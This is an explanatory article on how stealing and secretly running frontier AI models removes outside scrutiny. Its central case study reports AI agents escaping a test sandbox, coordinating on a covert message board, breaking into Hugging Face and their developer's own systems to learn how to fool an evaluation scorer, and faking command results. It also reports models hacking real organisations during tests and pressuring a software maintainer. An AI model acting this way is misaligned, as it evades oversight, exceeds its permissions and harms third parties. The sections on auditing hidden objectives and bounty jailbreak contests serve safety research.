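# Stolen AI models run in secret and the loss of outside scrutiny

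## What it means to steal a model and run it in secret

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, has billions of them, and the biggest have hundreds of billions or more. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines these with the weights layer by layer, and calculates a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights contain what the model learned in training, so anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer.

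Someone who steals the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and wants to hide the theft has to run the copy in secret. The most obvious danger is that an unknown party holds a powerful tool. Another is that accidents may result from faults that outsiders would otherwise have found. Developers learn about many faults in their models from people they do not control, including outside testers, customers, academics, journalists and sometimes the victims of accidents. Those people cannot examine a model that is kept hidden from them. Nobody has publicly documented a stolen frontier model running in secret, so the evidence on how much losing this outside scrutiny would matter comes from related cases.

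A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, about what a cheap portable drive holds. The thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, so the owner has nothing missing to notice. The thief also needs a description of how the layers connect, the table that turns text into numbers, and software to run the model, all of which are tiny by comparison. The hard part is getting enough specialised chips to hold the model in memory while it runs. For a frontier model, the thief is therefore likely to be a state, a large company or a group with access to somebody else's data centre.

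The stolen copy also lacks the safeguards that developers keep outside a commercial model's weights, such as filters that screen questions and answers, logs, staff who read the logs, and the power to close an account. It keeps behaviors learned in training, such as refusing to help with a weapon, though an operator who holds the weights can train them away.

### Distillation, stolen access and open release

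Much of what the press calls AI theft leaves the model's weights with its developer. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six China-based companies had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, describes the technique as capturing a model's outputs and then training a different model. The distiller sends many questions x, records the answers y, and looks for new weights θ′ that make those answers as probable as possible by maximising the sum of log p(y | x; θ′) over all the recorded pairs. The original weights θ never leave the developer's servers. The new weights θ′ need not resemble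 them, and the new model can even have a different size and design.

Given the same input, an unaltered copy of a stolen model's weights produces the same probabilities as the developer's own, so it has the same faults. A distilled model only imitates the original, so it shares some faults, lacks others and has some of its own. According to Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), extraction by query is hard to prove because the attacker uses the system "exactly as designed", only on a larger scale and with cleverer questions. A company can therefore sell a distilled model under its own name more easily than a stolen one, and outsiders can then test it like any other product.

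In a cheaper approach that security firms call LLMjacking, criminals steal the keys that let a company's software call a model, then run up the company's bill or sell the access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) gives figures from Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. A resale service called Jet Night offered unlimited use of models for about $60 a month. One supplier of stolen keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the security company Wiz counted at least 14 AI platforms that reported incidents between October and early November 2026, many of them involving a hunt for such keys. Wiz found no common flaw and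 too little evidence to blame one group.

In all these cases the model stays on the provider's machines, so any filters and logs the provider applies to that traffic remain in place, and the theft ends when someone revokes the key. Google's researchers think such revocations probably caused several outages that Jet Night announced to its customers. A frontier model may have attracted the same sort of intruder. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, a secondhand account based on Fortune's reporting, describes an outside group that used Anthropic's Mythos model continuously after gaining access, and a separate mistake that exposed nearly 2,000 of Anthropic's source code files for about three hours. Neither incident would have given outsiders a copy of the weights.

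When a developer releases a model openly, it publishes the same weights a thief would want, and anyone with the hardware may run, alter and examine them. A model can therefore receive a great deal of scrutiny while outsiders hold its weights. A stolen model run in secret loses that scrutiny because its operator wants to hide.

### The Fireworks breaches

The closest thing to weight theft in the news in autumn 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs and adapts models for more than 10,000 customers. It discovered a breach on 6 October and published its first notice three days later. Infobae reports that the company had by then found no evidence that the intruder reached models, training data or queries. On 23 October criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines, and the next day they used that access to run unauthorised work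 on the machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

On 9 November Fireworks revised its account, saying that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to the notice quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Other reporters took "incomplete models" to mean weights. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) lists a few customers' unfinished model weights among the stolen data, without tying them to either breach, and *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also mentions model weights.

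This falls far short of the theft of a frontier model. The breaches affected customers of Notion, a software company that had used Fireworks partly to run open-weight models, whose developers have already published the weights. The unfinished models seem likely to have been adaptations of such models, though this is not confirmed in any of the reports. If they were, the intruders took little that they could not have downloaded and reworked themselves. Investigators linked the early October breach to a financially motivated gang, and 杨 describes its aim as stealing access tokens for resale. None of the accounts mentions the gang running the models.

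The slow discovery is more revealing. Fireworks had hired Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, but about a month still passed between the notice that reported no sign of access to models and the notice that confirmed access. These thieves drew attention to themselves, so a careful thief who only copied a file and left could expect to go undetected for longer.

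### Why a thief would hide

If the theft is exposed, the owner can go to court, and the owner's government can retaliate with indictments, sanctions, tighter controls on chip exports, or an operation against the data centre where the copy runs. Exposure also weakens the advantage the thief gets from the model. For example, if an intelligence service's targets learn that it has a stolen model that is good at finding software flaws, they will patch their systems faster and re-examine old intrusions to see whether the service was responsible.

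Discovery can also close the route a thief used, and the autumn breaches give some idea of how fast. Fireworks revoked credentials, cut back privileges, isolated the affected systems and moved some of its training work to a better-protected environment. 杨 reports that the company saw no further successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October. After an alert from Wiz, Northflank, another hosting platform, told its customers to assume that all their stored credentials had leaked and to replace them. None of these steps would retrieve copied weights. But a frontier model falls behind its successors within months, so a spy who can come back to steal the next one may value the route more than any single copy.

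Not every thief has these reasons to hide. Wiz tracked one stolen key that was used for 14 to 120 calls a day at first, which Wiz took to be checks that the key still worked, and then for about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The resellers gave up stealth as soon as they wanted the money, and a service with paying subscribers has to advertise somewhere. The thieves with an incentive to stay hidden for years are mainly those who want the model for their own use. The clearest example is an intelligence service, and another is a company that wants the benefits of a rival's model without the lawsuit.

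The operator of a stolen model may hide the theft, the use, or both, but hidden use is what matters for outside scrutiny. A developer might well detect that someone copied its weights and still never learn who ran them, where, or for what.

### Which outside checks secrecy closes

External scrutiny means checking by people the operator does not control. Testers the operator employs and inspectors its own government has cleared count as internal oversight, however skilled they are. Secrecy affects some forms of external scrutiny more than others.

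- Public red-teaming, in which outsiders deliberately attack or provoke a system to find its failures, closes fully for the stolen copy, since nobody outside can send it a prompt. Outsiders may well go on attacking the developer's original.
- Bug bounties, payments to outsiders who report flaws, also close fully. An operator cannot advertise a reward for faults in a model it denies having. Nor is it likely to see the reports that reach the original developer, because bounty hunters usually send those in private.
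- Incident reports close partly. The operator files none, but an accident can have a victim who does: Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) told the public of an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system five days before OpenAI said that its own models were behind it, by the dating in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).
- Regulatory review closes fully for as long as the regulator does not know that the copy exists, whatever duties the law lays down on paper.
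- Open research closes partly. No academic can study the copy. Academics can still study the original, rival systems and open-weight models, and publish what they find.
- Ordinary users disappear fully if only the operator's staff touch the model. If the operator puts it behind some innocent-looking product, or turns it on people who do not know they are dealing with a machine, the channel stays partly open: they can complain about what reached them, but not trace it to a model they have never heard of.

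Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, treat a foreign actor's theft of a powerful model's weights as one of three emergencies for which the US government should prepare, along with loss of control over an AI system and the spread of biological weapons. They argue that such a theft is plausible but don't estimate its probability. Their remedies include regular interviews with employees of AI companies, a hotline staffed by specialists, and auditors stationed inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. These measures could help a government learn about danger at the developer's premises, but none would put anyone where the thief runs the model. Wasil and colleagues also warn that a leak or theft of the weights may significantly undermine the government's ability to respond.

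Someone running a stolen model in secret can still read every published paper, incident report and conference talk on AI failures. If the copy is unaltered, what outsiders publish about the original also applies to the copy. For example, when a researcher describes a question that makes the original produce instructions it should withhold, the thief can type the same question into the copy and get the same result. Someone who instead distilled the model, by training a new one on its outputs, would have to check whether the new model has the same fault. Any argument that secret operators can't learn about their model's faults has to account for what they can learn from published research.

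Published findings about the developer's model apply less and less to a stolen copy as the developer replaces or retrains its model and the operator tunes the copy for its own purposes. Outsiders mostly test commercial systems with the filters switched on, so they may never find or report a fault that the filters catch, even though the stolen copy, which runs without them, still has it. And if someone steals a model before release, as could happen with a frontier model comparable to the unfinished ones at Fireworks, there is no public testing of the original.

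A secret operator can also test the model itself, and a well-funded service could do so thoroughly, but tests done before use may miss problems. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. An open developer that misses something in the laboratory has a second chance to find it once people start using the product, though the public is exposed to the problem in the meantime. According to the same report, 700 million or more people use leading AI systems each week. A secret programme might have a staff of hundreds, so far fewer people would be there to notice a problem. Other developers would also not learn from the secret operator's accidents.

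When a stolen or leaked model is public, rather than run in secret, outsiders can study it, as they did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Meta announced LLaMA that February and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anybody download them. Meta had lost control of the weights as completely as if a spy had stolen them, and in June two US senators wrote to the company to ask how it had happened. Hobbyists made the model run on laptops, and university researchers trained a chatbot called Vicuna from it. That July a team from Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, used Vicuna to find strings of text that switched off its trained refusals, then showed that many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights were not public. Some of those researchers could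 have obtained LLaMA with Meta's permission, so the leak was not solely responsible for this work, and people with worse intentions also used the download. But the research made the weakness known to both the affected companies and the public.

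## How an AI accident became public: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In discussions of AI risk, a warning shot is an accident that falls short of catastrophe and alerts others to a danger. If only the operator knows about the accident, nobody else is warned. The best-documented warning shot so far began as a routine test at OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that take actions with tools over many steps, got out of OpenAI's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

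The public learned about the intrusion because the victim, the operator and several outside parties each took a step they could have skipped. An operator running the model in secret would have prevented some of those steps but could not have prevented the others.

### What OpenAI knew before the intrusion

According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the trouble began during training runs two months before the intrusion. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, although OpenAI had cut it off from the internet. The agent tried to reach the files through Artifactory, an internal service that supplies agents with software packages. It failed, but left a file behind. Four days later another agent used the service to leave a note asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating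 what OpenAI calls a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the public internet.

OpenAI's staff saw signs of this at least three times. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June responders traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test that were using the message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the package service down, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw the agents had used. The tests resumed on 7 July.

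The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen it in May and June. They fixed the software but missed that agents were cooperating to get round their restrictions. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Strange network activity is less alarming during a test of hacking skills than elsewhere, and the three signals probably stood out less at the time. But outsiders had no chance to interpret them differently, because OpenAI had told JFrog about a software flaw and had told nobody outside the company about the agents' behaviour.

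### Five days without a culprit

The test that led to the intrusion, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model must exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it ran the test without the filters and instructions it uses in its products. Two models took part in the intrusion: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, and a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release.

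On 8 July agents regained internet access and set up a new message board. Two days later one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Its alert system uses a language model to separate serious signals from routine ones, and the company then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. It tried commercial models first, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement and published its account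 on 16 July. It did not know which model had powered the attacker's agents, and thought the attacker might have tricked a commercial model into misbehaving or used an open-weight one without restrictions.

For the next five days, public accounts therefore described a deliberate attack. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before anything similar happened to them. That is sensible preparation against hackers, but it would not have helped an AI developer about to run a dangerous test.

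OpenAI's staff also read the notice, and on 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems, which nobody connected with Hugging Face at first. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It also reported that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the agents' account at the outside service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs these events from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, and Willison's favourite detail was that OpenAI discovered its responsibility by asking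 Hugging Face for help.

OpenAI announced its part in the incident on 21 July. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in the announcement that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company's business depends on openly shared models, so he has an interest in that conclusion. But neither company had established the connection alone, which supports his view.

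### What outsiders learned in August

OpenAI was slow to give details. Its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions at a press event on 23 July, and the next day the company promised a public technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). It published the report on 26 August, alongside a separate one by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the other 91, and that OpenAI had left out the prompt it gave the agents.

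According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The outsiders also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) had said they were trying to get the test's solutions. METR found that the agents could already generate the flags within hours of finding one another. They had read the research paper behind ExploitGym and inferred that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such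 check, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

A developer trying to prevent a repeat can lock the answers away if agents break in to steal them, but agents that try to deceive whatever is checking them are a problem for every method of supervision that relies on their records. METR found that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined contained faked results, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples were small experiments and easy to spot, and METR found no case in which agents had successfully altered their transcripts afterwards.

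METR's investigation had serious limits. OpenAI invited the three investigators to its premises for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in total. It set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the seven questions they could answer. The agreement did not cover what in training caused the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how OpenAI handled the incident. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not query the research model, which OpenAI had encrypted and also withdrawn from its own researchers. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

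There was also far too much material for three people to read, so METR handed much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that the model had lied. METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also discloses that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their conclusions.

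So outside scrutiny was narrow even in this case, and it happened because the company agreed to it. It was still worth having, because METR revised its account substantially each time it returned. The number of transcripts available grew from about 285 at the first visit to about 1,300 at the last. But the scrutiny fell well short of the investigations METR had called for just before the first visit, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

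### The same accident with a secret operator

If an intelligence service had stolen the research model and run the same test with the same mistakes, it would probably have run the model in much the same state that led to the intrusion. According to the security news site CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions of the commercial ChatGPT. Someone who steals only the weights doesn't get that software or those instructions, though a competent thief could write substitutes.

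Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It would therefore have noticed the intruder even if the operator had been running the model in secret, and it could have published the same notice. Detection and disclosure do depend on the victim, however. Hugging Face runs a public platform, and its notice advised users to change their access keys. A defence ministry that found the same intruder in its network might well tell nobody.

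Some accidents have no outside victim. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that from 13 to 19 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's network, gained administrator control of a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The public knows about this only because OpenAI chose to publish it. If the same thing happened inside a secret programme, outsiders would see no sign of it.

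A secret operator might take longer than OpenAI did to realise that a victim's notice described its own agents. OpenAI read Hugging Face's account and did not make the connection for several days. The two companies then confirmed it by comparing credentials, which a secret operator could not do without exposing itself. The operator could still compare its logs with the public description of the attack, so it would probably work out the truth eventually. But the people who read the news would have to be in contact with the people who ran the test, and even at OpenAI the late-May sighting never reached the leaders who needed it in July.

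An operator secretly running a stolen model would have reason not to admit such an accident, because doing so would also reveal the theft. Investigators might still identify the operator from the traces it left, as they might have identified OpenAI from the server name in Hugging Face's evidence. Otherwise the public would have had only the notice of 16 July, which described unknown attackers using an unknown model. People would have been warned about criminals with AI agents, which is a real danger, but they would not have learned that a developer had lost control of a test.

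No outsider would have seen OpenAI's records either. A victim's log contains the commands an intruder ran, but not the reasoning behind them or the events of the preceding months. OpenAI's records showed that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. They also showed that attempts to probe and tamper with the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded these attempts. Another developer could use these facts, which Hugging Face could not have discovered from its own servers, to prevent the same accident by removing impossible tasks or checking what its own training rewards.

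Secrecy would also have affected people with no connection to either company. The agents broke in partly through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, and OpenAI reported these to JFrog so that JFrog could fix them for all its customers. An intelligence service might prefer to keep such a flaw for its own use. Every other user would then remain exposed to a weakness that at least one AI model had already found.

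### Other companies search their own logs

The clearest evidence that OpenAI's admission made a difference is a review by its rival Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after the admission and in response to it, and describes it in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. The earliest dated from April.

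In all three cases, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. An older model, Opus 4.7, got into a company's database and continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation and published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

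Anthropic had held records of the April incidents for about three months without noticing the break-ins, and the two victims it reached had not noticed them either. Hugging Face's notice had been public for a week before Anthropic began its review, but Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted it. This is the company's own account, and it has reason to present itself as conscientious. However, the dates fit, and few companies would invent a story in which they had overlooked three break-ins. If OpenAI had been a secret operator, these incidents would probably have stayed hidden for longer, perhaps for good.

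The other disclosures that summer are harder to trace to OpenAI's. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems in tests before release, according to Axios. OpenAI's disclosure may have encouraged both organisations to publish, but the timing alone does not show that it led them to look for such incidents.

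OpenAI also looked further, and on 28 July it reported that its models had used exposed credentials to get into a handful of accounts at other online services, some of them in unrelated tests. METR points out that agents from other companies have improvised message boards too. When several companies publish such incidents, it becomes clear that they are part of a pattern and not a freak event at one company.

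A secret operator could have used OpenAI's announcement, as it can use published research. It could have searched its own test logs, as Anthropic did, and fixed whatever it found without telling anyone.

The public disclosures also prompted companies to slow down. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for several weeks. It had resumed most of that training by the time it described the pause on 31 August. Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second major laboratory to disclose a pause. Companies may take similar steps in private, but these cannot influence rivals that do not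 know about them.

### What publicity did not achieve

The case for outside scrutiny would be stronger if the publicity had led to lasting obligations. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to demand more details, CyberScoop reported, and Alabama's sent a subpoena for information two days before the technical report came out. The US federal government did not respond with binding rules on AI, and the companies decided for themselves how long to pause, what to publish and whom to let in. A sceptic could say that the companies carried on despite the public warning, so the world would have lost little if the accident had happened to a secret operator instead.

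That is too pessimistic, since what Anthropic found and what JFrog learned about software flaws both reduced risks without any new law. The sceptic is right, though, that a warning shot informs people but does not force anyone to act.

A different objection is that operators can learn from accidents in private. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, and its staff began shutting down the tests and repairing the damage before the public knew the company was involved. If Hugging Face had published nothing, OpenAI would still have found a compromised research cluster and a collection of stolen credentials. A secret operator with equally good monitoring would have much of the same information and a strong reason to act on it, because an agent that breaks into other people's systems can expose the whole programme.

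Before the intrusion, in early July, OpenAI dealt privately with the compromise of Artifactory, closed the hole, and restarted its tests within two days. The agents found another way out on 8 July. By 23 July, after the intrusion, OpenAI had shut down the work it knew of involving that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Publicity was not necessarily the reason for this stronger response, because the intrusion was also far more serious. But OpenAI did not correct the underlying behaviour after the private accident, even though its own staff had seen the evidence.

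OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI has since adjusted its monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one. In July, Anthropic described its own three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. In a later, harsher assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

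## What outside testers find that developers miss

Staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice the accidents of 2026, but nobody can rerun those accidents to see whether outsiders would have done better. Researchers have instead deliberately planted faults in models and counted who finds them, and developers have let volunteers, rivals and government testers examine real models. Not all of the results favour the outsiders.

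### Searching for a planted goal

In an auditing game, one team hides a fault in a model and other teams look for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. A red team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a second program that scores the language model's answers during training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Four blue teams who did not know this objective then questioned the model, examined its internal calculations and searched its training data. Three of them found the objective, relying heavily on samples of the training data. The fourth had no such samples and failed.

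Four teams are too few to settle much, and the losing team may have had other handicaps. But the result matters for model theft because a model's weights do not contain its training data. A spy who copies only the weights starts in roughly the losing team's position, while the developer still has the records that helped the winners. A secret operator therefore lacks some of the developer's advantages as well as those of outside testers.

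Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the value of different kinds of access on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as undue deference to users or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and one correct guess was enough for the run to count as a success.

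The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by giving the model many varied pieces of raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity, which require the weights, helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on versions that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training, but made almost no difference on comparable versions that had learned from example conversations. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3 per cent.

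A thief gains less from holding the weights than one might expect. But the agent often failed to use evidence its tools had found, and a skilled person might do better with the same access. Even the best tools lost most of their advantage on model versions that had learned from examples and had the stronger concealment training. Accidental faults may be more like the faults in these versions than those in the others, since nobody writes a description of an accidental fault for the model to learn from.

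### A real model with an unexplained habit

In October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses and governments, found that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, and the model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use tools before it tried the upload. The attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, Cohere saw such attempts in fewer than one in 100,000 actions.

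Rare behaviour is easy to miss. If a model does something once in every 100,000 actions on average, a tester would have to watch about 300,000 actions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, since the chance of not seeing it is 0.99999 multiplied by itself 300,000 times, or about 0.05. A thief who ran many agents could easily reach that number of actions, but someone or something would also have to check the logs for the behaviour.

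Cohere had the weights, as a thief would, and could run the model as often as it liked, but it still could not explain why the model tried to send data to a Beijing server. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that Cohere considered two explanations, a harmless leftover from training or a deliberate mechanism for contacting Alibaba, and said that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model could tell which was right. Other researchers thought a leftover more likely. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* explains that if the training exercises routinely stored files on Alibaba's servers, the model could have learned to do so by default.

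Critics also objected that Cohere had found the trigger by typing the beginning of a network command and letting the model complete it, which may have steered the model towards the behaviour. Cohere replied that the first attempt had happened without this help, and published its raw logs and a script for reproducing the result. One sceptic who read them accepted that the model could invent suspicious addresses but found no evidence of a backdoor, according to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*. The criticism was useful because Cohere competes with Alibaba and could benefit if governments grew warier of Chinese models.

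A secret operator might have found the same habit in a stolen model, and would have had a special reason to worry, because a copy that contacts its developer's servers could expose the theft. But the operator's engineers would have had to interpret the behaviour without the training records or the critics.

### Volunteers against Anthropic's filters

Public contests test whether large numbers of people help find flaws. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could defeat its constitutional classifiers, a new kind of filter for dangerous content. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would make the model answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people tried for two months and none succeeded. The research paper of the same name (2025) estimates that they spent 4,720 hours trying,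 with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

That version of the filters also blocked too many harmless questions and was expensive to run. In February 2025 Anthropic put an improved version online for a week and let anyone attack it, this time with eight questions. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations with it. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

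The second contest shows how few people may find a fault. If Anthropic had drawn 20 of the 339 participants at random, the group would have had about a 22 per cent chance of including at least one of the four who succeeded, and about a 6 per cent chance of including the one with the universal jailbreak. The contest does not prove that a crowd beats invited testers, because the filters were different, there were fewer questions, and an automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer counted.

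A later round of testing suggests how far hired experts can make up for a small number of testers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 prompts against the earlier kind of filter, or about one in 53,000. Against a newer version, testers in the bounty programme found five in 569,000 prompts, and none was a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme, of the kind a wealthy intelligence service could hire, did find universal jailbreaks for the newer version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

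A group secretly running a stolen model would have little reason to hire outside testers to get past the developer's filters, because the stolen copy runs without those filters. Contests to break such filters are more useful as evidence of how people find rare faults in general.

### Rival laboratories

In June and early July 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's part, in which an AI agent held thousands of simulated conversations with four OpenAI models. The reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's best models on most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with plainly dangerous requests, including ones for advice on planning terrorist attacks, when their instructions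 encouraged it. In most of these cases a simple direct request was enough. OpenAI was already selling both models, although its products may have had filters that the tests left out.

OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's models refused as many as 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, and resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its own models. OpenAI described its lessons mainly as confirmation, since the problems Anthropic found in OpenAI's models generally matched areas it was already working on. OpenAI also found the less conventional scenarios in Anthropic's tests useful for checking whether its models behaved well in situations it had not prioritised.

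When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, the outside testers had less access than the developers. Anthropic's researchers could not see the OpenAI models' private reasoning, and their tools did not work with o3-pro, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time. But each company brought tests that the other had not designed. Bowman and colleagues argue that designing such tests involves so many choices that no single team can explore them all.

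A secret operator could run some of these tests on a stolen model without anyone's permission, because Anthropic has been releasing its test materials for others to use. But the operator could not ask a rival's safety team to try something new.

### What happened when a government ran the tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the best public example of the kind of tester a state might clear to examine a secret model. Developers let it test their models before release with some filters switched off. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

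In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

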